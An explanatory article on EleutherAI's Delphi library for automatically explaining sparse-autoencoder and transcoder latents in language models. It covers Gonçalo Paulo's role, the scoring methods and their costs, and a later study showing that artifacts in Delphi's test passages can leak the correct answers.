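# Gonçalo Paulo and Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for automated interpretability

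## What Delphi is, and Gonçalo Paulo's part in building it

Delphi is an open-source software library that uses language models to describe what happens inside other language models. It collects pieces of text that activate one internal unit of a model, prompts a second model to write a short description of what those texts have in common, and then tests how well the description predicts the unit's behaviour on other text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, released the library in July 2024. Gonçalo Paulo, a researcher on the institute's interpretability team, ran many of the first experiments with it and is first author of the paper that describes it. His colleague Caden Juang wrote most of the original code.

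### Neurons, latents and the problem of scale

A language model converts each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers who studied single neurons, each of which is one position in such a list, found that most are "polysemantic", meaning they fire in contexts that have little to do with one another, so no short description fits them well.

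A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one way around the difficulty, is a small network with a single hidden layer. Its encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from the rest. Each hidden unit is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out to explain SAEs in which fewer than 60 latents were active at any one time. One of their example latents activates on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its explanation begins, "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".

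A transcoder has the same build and a different target. An SAE reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input of one component of the model, usually a feedforward layer, and predicts that component's output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output and called the result a skip transcoder:

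$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the component's input, $W_1$ the encoder and $W_2$ the decoder. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero; the three authors tried $k$ of 32, 64 and 128. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is the linear path, which they believe removes the need for the latents to reproduce the component's linear behavior. Without that term, the formula describes an ordinary transcoder, and if the target is then $x$ itself, it describes an SAE.

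These networks make the units easier to interpret, but also far more numerous. The SAEs that EleutherAI used for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, have about 132,000 latents each, or 1.5 million in total. Someone who labelled one latent a minute, forty hours a week, would need about twelve years to finish.

In Delphi, a language model called the explainer reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. A scorer, often the same model, then uses the explanation to answer questions about passages the explainer was not shown. The two main tests are detection, in which the scorer judges which whole passages activate the latent, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the right ones.

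### The method Delphi set out to replace

The idea of having one model explain another's units predates Delphi by a year. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read text excerpts with the neuron's activation beside every token and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some text, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. This test, called simulation scoring, scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Nick Cammarata first proposed having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders worked out the first version of the simulation test.

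The team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons and published the explanations, scores and code. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement of the paper, reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or better. The low scores were partly due to polysemantic neurons, which no short explanation can capture, and SAE latents have since done much better on the same test. OpenAI also acknowledged that the procedure was "quite compute intensive", and switching from neurons to latents did not fix that.

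Most of the expense comes from predicting a value for every token. Simulating one latent on five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, according to EleutherAI's post announcing the library, compared with about 780 prompt tokens and 12 output tokens for detection or fuzzing. At API prices on 30 July 2024, explaining and scoring the 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would have cost about $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000.

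The $1,300 deserves a second look, because it seems to pay for a very thin test. The post also lists prices per million latents, and these assume five test passages per latent. At those rates 1.5 million latents come to about $8,900 with Claude, close to the $8,500 in the headline figures, so the headline figures probably assume five passages too. In the later paper Paulo and colleagues costed a more serious test, with 100 passages per latent:

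| Scoring method | Llama 70b, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the Llama rate, detection alone on all 1.5 million latents would cost nearly $9,000. Detection and fuzzing are still cheaper than simulation, but how much cheaper depends on the simulation method. All-at-once simulation costs only about five times as much as fuzzing, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models do not expose those probabilities, so the $31,500 price for Claude is hypothetical. A researcher without a local model would have to simulate token by token, which costs about thirty times as much as detection or fuzzing.

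Delphi's standard pipeline writes one explanation per latent, scores it and stops. OpenAI had already raised its explanations' scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise each explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. EleutherAI listed a similar loop among its future directions in 2024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando have since built one, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). Their agent proposes competing hypotheses about a latent and tests them with targeted prompts. On Google's Gemma-2 models, it improved on one-shot explanations. This fits EleutherAI's original idea of using a cheap method to map a model's latents and slower, more expensive ones to study the latents that turn out to matter.

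### From sae-auto-interp to Delphi

ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 18 June 2024. EleutherAI announced the library six weeks later under the title *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, and at that point the repository bore the plain name sae-auto-interp. The paper followed in October 2024. With it the team released ready-made explanations for SAEs on Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b, in collaboration with Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

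The library's name changed from sae-auto-interp to Delphi early in 2025. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) still linked to a branch of sae-auto-interp, but by 28 March the ecosyste.ms entry read EleutherAI/delphi and listed sae-auto-interp as a former name. The January date is less certain than the March one because the paper's link may already have been out of date. The new name refers to the temple of Apollo at Delphi and its inscription, "Know Thyself".

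The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, with a code link under the new name. Paulo and colleagues had revised the abstract by then. They replaced "explanations" with "interpretations", which refers to the same thing, and dropped a sentence on how similar SAEs from neighbouring layers are.

The library also expanded beyond SAEs, the only networks covered in the 2024 announcement. In January 2025 Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran the pipeline on transcoders, whose latents scored higher than those of SAEs, and by March the library's documentation covered both kinds of network. EleutherAI's example command for new users now explains the latents of a skip transcoder on Pythia 160M, one of the institute's small models.

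EleutherAI distributes Delphi under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Since the rename, it has also published the library as a Python package, eai-delphi, which was at version 0.1.3 in April 2026. As of mid-December 2025, the repository's latest change was on 8 December, according to Good First Issue's listing, *EleutherAI/delphi*. Reproducing the published numbers requires older code. The paper's scripts are in the article_version branch, and most of the experiments from the 2024 announcement are in the Experiments branch.

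### Who did what

According to the contributions statement in the July 2024 announcement, Juang wrote most of the code and devised the methods and the framework. He also ran the experiments on sorting latents into types, and applied the pipeline to a published circuit, a set of connected latents that a model uses to classify biographies by profession. Paulo, the paper's first author, ran the experiments on explanation and scoring and analysed the results. He and Juang wrote the text together.

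To compare machine-written explanations with a person's, Paulo explained 35 randomly chosen GPT-2 latents by hand, while the models explained 350. The human baseline in that first comparison therefore comes from one researcher and a small sample, so the error bars in the published plots are wide.

Nora Belrose, now EleutherAI's head of interpretability, supervised the project, reviewed the manuscript and trained the SAEs for Llama 3 8b. Jacob Drori designed many of the prompts and contributed initial ideas, and the paper's acknowledgements credit him with helping to develop the new scoring techniques early on. Sam Marks suggested how to frame the difference between latents that only correlate with certain text and latents that cause a certain output. Alex Mallen is the paper's second author, ahead of Juang and Belrose, but he is not listed in the 2024 credits, and the author order does not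 show which parts he did.

Paulo and Belrose divided the work similarly on two papers from January 2025. For the transcoder study, Belrose had the idea and proposed the skip connection, while Paulo trained most of the networks, ran the experiments and analysed the data. For *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, the two had the idea together, Belrose trained the transcoders, and Paulo ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Going by the documented contributions, Paulo was Delphi's principal experimenter and the lead author of its paper. Juang did most of the design of the original software.

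Paulo came to the field from physics. According to his CV, hello.cv's *Gonçalo Santos Paulo*, he took two physics degrees at the University of Lisbon and a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics at Sapienza University of Rome. His thesis was on computational models of how liquids enter water-repellent materials, and he stayed at Sapienza as a postdoc, working on nanopores that behave like electronic memory. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists him as a member of technical staff on the interpretability team, alongside Belrose and David Johnston. ML Anthology's *Paulo, Gonçalo* page lists two papers with Belrose at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. One of them, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Generating Explanations*, describes a way to judge SAEs without writing explanations, the step that Delphi automates.

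Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years for Belrose's interpretability research and for hiring others to assist her. The Delphi paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave. In both January 2025 papers, Paulo and Belrose state that an Open Philanthropy grant paid for their positions. They do not identify the grant, but the terms of the four-year grant match this use.

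## How Delphi records activations and writes explanations

EleutherAI's guide to the library, *Automated Interpretability*, gives newcomers one command to try first. It runs Delphi on Pythia 160M and a skip transcoder for the feedforward network in layer 5. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, and the command is set to explain the first 100. Delphi records where the latents fire in ten million tokens of text, prompts an explainer with some of the passages, saves the explanations and runs the detection test on them.

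### Recording the activations

Delphi takes the text from a default dataset, which the guide's sample code cuts into sequences of 256 tokens, and runs it through Pythia and the transcoder. For every token the transcoder produces 32,768 numbers. Keeping them all would mean storing

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 32{,}768 \approx 330 \text{ billion values,}$$

or about 655 gigabytes at two bytes each, for one layer of a very small model. But all except 32 of the numbers for each token are zero. Delphi stores only the non-zero ones, along with their positions:

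$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 32 = 320 \text{ million values.}$$

That is 1,024 times fewer. The files shrink by less than that because they also store the positions, but they fit on an ordinary disk.

The cache also holds the tokens, so Delphi can later rebuild any passage without running Pythia again. Delphi splits the cache into files that each cover one range of latents across all the text. A job that explains only the first 100 latents therefore doesn't need to load the whole cache.

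If the latents all fired equally often, each would have about 9,800 activations in the cache, far more than an explanation requires. Delphi's constructor cuts the cached text into short windows, and its sampler divides each latent's windows into a set for the explainer and a test set for the scorer. Delphi sends prompts to the explainer in parallel batches. The default explainer is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights compressed to four bits each. Users can run the model on their own machines or pay for access through OpenRouter, an online service. The guide's sample code writes each explanation to a text file named after its latent.

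When EleutherAI timed an early version of Delphi in 2024, using a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single workstation graphics card, each explanation took about three seconds to write. At that rate, explaining the 100 latents in the example would take about five minutes, and explaining all 32,768 would take a little over a day.

### What the explainer reads

For their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fired, and neighbouring active tokens share one pair of brackets. A list of the active tokens and their activation strengths follows each passage.

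The prompt includes worked examples. One contains three passages with marked idioms, including "over the moon", whose three tokens have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. The answer given in the example is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The model is told to describe the pattern briefly, without mentioning the brackets or listing alternative explanations, and to put its answer on the last line after a fixed tag.

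OpenAI's earlier prompt put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. EleutherAI's format keeps the text readable and includes the activations only as a supplement. When Paulo and colleagues removed the activation strengths, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.75 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.73. Most of the useful information comes from which tokens are in brackets. If a latent fires on many tokens, Delphi can bracket only those above a chosen fraction of the passage's highest activation.

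### Which settings made a difference

Paulo and colleagues tested these choices on more than 500 latents, mostly from an SAE with about 131,000 latents per layer on Google's Gemma 2 9b. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer, and also the explainer unless they were comparing explainers. It judged each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. An explanation taken at random from another latent scored about 0.51 on both tests, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The medians were:

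| Choice | Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Whole range, at random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Whole range, by quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Length of each example | 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 |
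| | 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning | Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Fuzzing scores depend more on which latent Delphi is explaining than on any of these choices. With the standard settings, the middle half of the latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86, a range about three times as wide as the largest gap between medians in the table. Differences of 0.01 are too small to justify choosing one setting over another.

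Paulo and colleagues place the most emphasis on where the examples come from. Earlier work had often used the passages that activate a unit most strongly. These produce concise, specific explanations that are better at ruling out passages that do not activate the latent, but the explanations miss many of the weaker activations. Sampling across the whole range of activation strengths produces broader explanations that cover more of the weaker activations.

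Part of this advantage comes from the tests, which also draw their activating passages from the whole range. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that matching the two distributions should raise scores, and the later paper adds that the gain would disappear if the test used only the strongest activations. On a third test, which compares an explanation with passages by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), explanations from the strongest activations scored higher, with a median of 0.70 against 0.68 for sampling by quantile. Broad sampling is the better default for learning everything a latent responds to, but there is less reason to use it when only strong activations matter.

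More examples helped up to 40, but going to 60 brought no further gain. Paulo and colleagues also concluded that example length made no significant difference. Their detection scores don't fit that conclusion well, because doubling the length from 32 to 64 tokens lowered the median by 0.04, twice the gap between top and broad sampling on the same test.

EleutherAI tried chain of thought in its first experiments on GPT-2, having the explainer model write out its reasoning before giving an explanation. The model listed notable tokens, looked for features the passages shared, and then wrote its explanation. It tended to "overthink", in the team's word, and to produce vague descriptions based on irrelevant details. On Gemma, chain of thought hardly changed the scores but made the explanations take much longer to write, so Paulo and colleagues left it out of their main runs.

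EleutherAI also tried giving the explainer a list of the next tokens that a latent promotes. It found these tokens by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The list did not improve the explanations' scores much, but the tests were unlikely to show a benefit because they cover only which input text activates a latent, not how the latent affects the output. The list clearly helped with one latent in Pythia, which fired on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks. Llama found no pattern in them. When given the list of promoted tokens, which included "her", "she" and "herself", Llama revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

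### The choice of explainer

Moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama raised the medians by 0.06 and 0.04, the largest improvement in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 70B. Paulo and colleagues suggest this may be because they had tuned the prompt for Llama, and that Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it.

The human explanations scored about the same as both models' on fuzzing and detection but higher on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so the human explanations may have contained detail that the easier tests missed, and the models may still have had room to improve. The comparison covers only 100 latents. All three explainer models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the results give little idea of how well a current model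 would do.

For a large job, cost was a good reason to prefer the cheaper model, since Claude's scores in the table don't justify its higher price. According to EleutherAI, writing a million explanations with Claude cost about $3,400 at July 2024 prices, even with a shorter prompt than the paper's.

### The buffer latent and the food latent

Individual latents differ widely in how they respond to the source of the examples, which the medians do not show. Paulo and colleagues describe two latents from the same Gemma SAE with opposite results.

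The first, in layer 8, fires on passages about buffers. From its strongest activations, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". This explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. But the latent also fires, more weakly, on words such as "Buffy" and "buffs". When shown examples from the whole range of activations, the explainer added these words to its description, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

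Even the better explanation may not be the right one. It joins two unrelated ideas, separation and slang, with an "or". The passages printed in the paper also include "buffets", the footballer Buffon and a council that "rebuffs" a mayor. Most of the passages contain the letters "buff", a simpler pattern that is missing from both explanations. An explanation can evidently score above 0.9 by listing most of the cases without identifying what they have in common.

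The second latent, in layer 32, fires on text about food. This time the broad sample misled the explainer, which wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession". That is true of much English text, and the explanation scored barely above chance, with 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Given the strongest activations, the explainer wrote "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved", with details about leftovers, eating and serving. This explanation scored 0.89 on both tests.

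Those tests covered the food latent's whole activation range, so the food pattern was also present in weakly activating text, where the explainer had failed to find it. Anyone who had seen only the broad-sample score would probably have concluded that the latent had no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose later wrote in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) that such scores measure a latent's interpretability only indirectly and can change with choices made while generating the explanation.

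One remedy would be to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher. That would have worked for both latents, but with about twice the computation. Choosing the higher score would also slightly inflate the results, unless the chosen explanations were scored again on new passages.

### Showing the explainer what does not activate a latent

All the prompts in these experiments contained only activating passages, which can make it hard to tell how specific a latent is. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With no counterexamples in the prompt, an explainer could reasonably answer "the word stop", which is too broad. Adding randomly chosen non-activating passages would seldom help, because most of them do not contain the word.

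Delphi now has an option to search for more informative counterexamples. It embeds the activating and non-activating windows with a small model, then uses FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, to find non-activating windows that resemble the activating ones. The guide calls these hard negatives. When a user selects this option, Delphi switches to a contrastive explainer, whose prompt contains both kinds of passage. For the "stop" latent, a useful hard negative would be a sentence that contains "stop" without either of the words that trigger the latent. The search may not find one, because it compares passages by overall meaning and a common word like "stop" can occur in text on any subject.

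In the guide's sample settings, the prompt has at most 15 activating and 5 non-activating passages. The paper used 40 activating passages, and in the earlier experiments prompts with 10 or 20 scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower. None of Paulo and colleagues' experiments used the contrastive explainer, so they don't show whether including non-activating passages makes up for having fewer activating ones.

Other researchers have adopted parts of the idea. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a prompt with ten activating and ten non-activating passages, though both sets were chosen at random. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a study of how chat training changes a model, the explainer received only activating passages, ten from each third of the activation range. Hard negatives were added later, to make the detection test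 more difficult.

### Rare latents and long patterns

Delphi can explain a latent only if the latent fires in the cached text. In ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large web-based dataset, 30% of the latents in the larger Gemma SAE fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired. An average latent in that SAE would fire a few thousand times in that many tokens. The paper's procedure uses 40 passages for the explanation and another 100 for the test. Because several activations can fall in the same passage, even 200 activations are barely enough.

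Most of the silent latents are not dead. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a version of the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, and the share with fewer than 200 activations fell to 15%. Longer sequences also reduced the share that never fired, from 15% at 256 tokens to 5% at 1,024, the length used to train the SAE. In the smaller Gemma SAE, which has about 16,000 latents per layer, only around 10% of latents had fewer than 200 activations on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues infer that the larger SAE learned more dataset-specific latents. A user with a large SAE should therefore cache text close to what the SAE was trained on, and probably more than ten million tokens of it.

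Patterns that extend beyond 32 tokens are harder to explain. A latent might fire on a name only when the same name appeared a hundred tokens earlier. Delphi would record the activation, since the cached sequence is long enough, but the explainer's window would leave out the earlier mention, so the latent would seem to respond to names in general. Paulo and colleagues also cut their windows without regard to where the active tokens fell. If the active token is third in its window, the explainer receives only two of the tokens before it. The tokens after it cannot have affected the activation, because Gemma and Pythia process text from left to right.

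Longer windows would include the missing text, but in the paper's comparison, 64-token examples scored worse than 32-token ones. Paulo and colleagues believe 32 tokens are enough for most latents. They still expect latents with longer patterns to be important, and listed better methods for them as future work.

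## How Delphi scores an explanation

Delphi treats an explanation as a classifier, so anyone who has read it should be able to sort new passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not. An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. For EleutherAI's "stop" latent, the explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while one that mentions "stop" only after "don't" has high precision but misses every "stop" after "won't".

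Simulation scoring, the older test, is lenient towards the first mistake. It concentrates on activating passages, where a simulator can mark every "stop" and still match the true activations well. Those passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE latent, according to Paulo and colleagues, who consider it more important to tell them apart from the rest than to predict exact strengths. They also argue that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of a latent's variance. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of its non-zero activations divided by their mean. A predictor that outputs this mean whenever the latent fires, and zero otherwise, accounts for the following share of the variance:

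$$R^2 = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}$$

When $p$ is close to zero, that figure is 80% if $\kappa$ is 0.5 and 50% if $\kappa$ is 1. The argument is therefore stronger for latents that fire at a fairly constant strength.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and five shuffled passages. It returns a list of five digits, with a 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the latent and a 0 for the others. Fuzzing works the same way, except that double angle brackets mark some tokens in each passage, and a 1 means every marked token fits the explanation.

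Both prompts contain worked examples. One set uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", with these passages and answers:

| Passage, shortened | Detection answer | Tokens marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" | 1 | "tight end" | 1 |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks to the" | 0 | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
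| "tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | 1 | "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | 1 |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | – | – |
| Videos that are not eligible for ads | 0 | – | – |
| Offensive line coaches | – | "about", "men" | 0 |
| Running backs and a defensive end | – | "running backs", "end" | 1 |

The passage about coaches shows what fuzzing adds, because its subject is football but the marks are on the wrong words. The detection answers are less consistent, since only the tackle passage gets a 1 even though a defensive end is also a football position. The detection prompt also includes an instruction to return 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", apparently left over from fuzzing, since detection passages have no labels.

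The score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives accepted}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives rejected}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

EleutherAI's first detection runs used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per latent. A scorer that labeled every passage as activating would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%. The paper used equal numbers of each, so its balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

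Other metrics are also in use, and their values are not interchangeable. Delphi's printed summary includes F1, which combines precision and recall. A scorer that always answers 1 gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports AUC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive above a random negative.

The negatives for fuzzing have changed since the library's release. In July 2024 EleutherAI made them by marking tokens in activating passages on which the latent had not fired, so the scorer had to identify which words mattered. It found that fuzzing "utterly fails" on these mislabelled passages, and suspected that the task was too hard. By default, the current code marks tokens in non-activating passages instead, though its "active" option uses the original design. The default is easier because the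 scorer can often reject a passage for its subject alone. This may be why fuzzing and detection scores had a correlation of 0.73 in the paper, whereas in 2024 they showed no correlation for explanations written from randomly sampled passages.

Randomly chosen negatives make both tests even easier because they seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. When EleutherAI drew detection's negatives from passages that activate the ten most similar latents, balanced accuracy fell from above 0.8 to about chance. Some of these passages probably also activated the latent being explained, since similar latents often fire on the same text and the team had not filtered out the overlaps. The hard negatives in the current package also address the weakness of random negatives.

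### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Surprisal scoring requires no answers from the scorer, which is a base model, trained only to predict text. The model reads the explanation followed by a passage, and Delphi records how probable it finds the passage. Delphi then repeats the measurement with a fixed stand-in for the explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". For a passage $x$, an explanation $z$ and the stand-in $\tilde z$, the explanation's information value is

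$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z).$$

An explanation about tight ends should make the Gronkowski passage easier to predict, but should have little effect on how predictable the passage about months is. The score is the AUC of $V$, so 0.5 is again chance.

In embedding scoring, Delphi treats the explanation as a search query and ranks the passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. The score is the AUC of that ranking. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model did not improve the scores significantly.

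Embedding is the cheapest test because the model generates no text. It costs about $50 per 100,000 latents with 100 passages each, while detection with Llama 70B costs more than ten times as much.

### Intervention scoring

All four tests concern the text that activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that promotes words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. Its detection score was 0.6.

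For these output latents, the explainer needs different evidence. It reads a few prompts, each with a list of the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers increased the latent's activation. To score the resulting explanation, they have the model continue other prompts, with and without the intervention, and measure how probable a scorer finds the explanation after reading each continuation:

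$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of normal continuations, $G_I(x)$ is the distribution of continuations under the intervention, $M$ is the scorer, and $z$ is the explanation. $S$ is the average rise in the explanation's log-probability when the scorer is given text generated under the intervention instead of normal text. If the explanation is "fruits and vegetables" and the intervention makes the model write about oranges, $S$ should be well above zero.

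A strong enough intervention would score well for a trivial reason. It could force the model to produce the same words after every prompt, and those words would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

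The two distributions are the model's next-token predictions without and with the intervention. For each latent, the team used a binary search to adjust the size of the intervention until $\sigma$ was within about 10% of a target. They scored each explanation on 30 prompts, each cut off at the first token that activated the latent and then continued for at most eight tokens.

In layer 32, many latents with low fuzzing scores had effects on the output that the explainer could describe well. Intervention scores for the trained SAE differed clearly from those for an SAE with random weights or for shuffled explanations. But the correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores was only slightly negative, so a low fuzzing score is weak evidence that a latent is an output latent. In early layers almost no latent scored well, probably because those layers are further from the output.

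The current package includes all five methods as well as simulation. According to the settings file in EleutherAI's repository, the main command accepts only detection, fuzzing, simulation and intervention. *Automated Interpretability* directs users to separate example scripts for surprisal and embedding. Its sample code contains a "RecallScorer", which seems to be an older name for the detection scorer.

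Delphi's intervention score differs slightly from the one in the paper. By default, the code applies an intervention of fixed size, rather than tuning it for each latent to reach a target KL divergence, and divides the change in log-probability by the average KL divergence. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because they would rank latents the same way only if the effect on the score grew in proportion to the divergence.

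### Agreement with people and between tests

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale. They also compared the automatic scores with one another on 800 explanations. The rank correlations were:

| Score | With human ratings | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
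| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With only 81 explanations, a 95% interval around fuzzing's 0.69 is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so its lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. The rating scale may also have favoured fuzzing, since the top grade was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens". Surprisal and embedding agreed much less with human ratings, though they agreed closely with each other (0.79).

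Fuzzing and detection can give the same explanation very different scores, as they did for one latent in layer 8 of Gemma. The latent fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". The explainer described it as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, below chance. In fuzzing, the verb was marked, so the scorer could easily match it to the explanation. In detection, the scorer had to pick out passages containing such a verb with nothing marked, and almost every English passage contains one. It rejected the two passages above and accepted others that did not activate the latent. The explanation identifies the kind of token but omits the context that makes the latent fire.

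Fuzzing can also give an explanation a much higher score than simulation does. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, whereas a simulator must predict which parts of the address activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible.

The scores of real explanations should be judged against two baselines rather than against zero. Explanations taken at random from other latents score close to chance on fuzzing, detection and embedding, and their median simulation score is -0.02. When the team ran the whole pipeline on an SAE with random weights, the median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, about 0.2 below those of the trained SAE.

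The choice of scorer also matters. For the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with either Llama 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer, but 0.70 with Llama 8B. However, the paper reports identical fuzzing and detection figures, including the quartiles, for Llama 8B as explainer. Either one row is a copying error, or Llama 8B both wrote and scored the explanations in the same run, in which case the table does not isolate the scorer's effect.

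### Clues in the test passages

A high score might reflect something other than the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used Delphi's code to build test passages for 50 GPT-2 latents and looked for clues to the correct answers in how the code built them. In a 32-token negative, Delphi's default fuzzing code always marks the token at index 24, counting from zero, along with other tokens chosen using a fixed random seed. In positives, the marks depend on where the latent fired, and only 4.3% have a mark at index 24.

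Consider a rule that answers 1 unless there is a mark at index 24. It rejects every negative and accepts the 95.7% of positives with no mark there:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.957 + 1.000) \approx 0.978$$

The rule uses neither the explanation nor the text, yet it scores far above the paper's median of 0.76 for real explanations, though the paper tested different latents. Another rule, based only on the number of marks, scores 0.944. Centring the passages on the latent's strongest activation removes the clue at index 24 but leaves one at index 31, and a rule using that clue scores 0.994.

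Chen also found that Delphi resets the random seed to the same value before choosing passages for the explainer and for the test, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. The effect on scores is probably modest. If the scorer accepted 70% of new positives and, in the extreme case, all ten repeated ones, it would accept 76% overall, which would raise balanced accuracy by 0.03. That is still as large as the difference the paper found between showing the explainer 10 examples and showing it 40.

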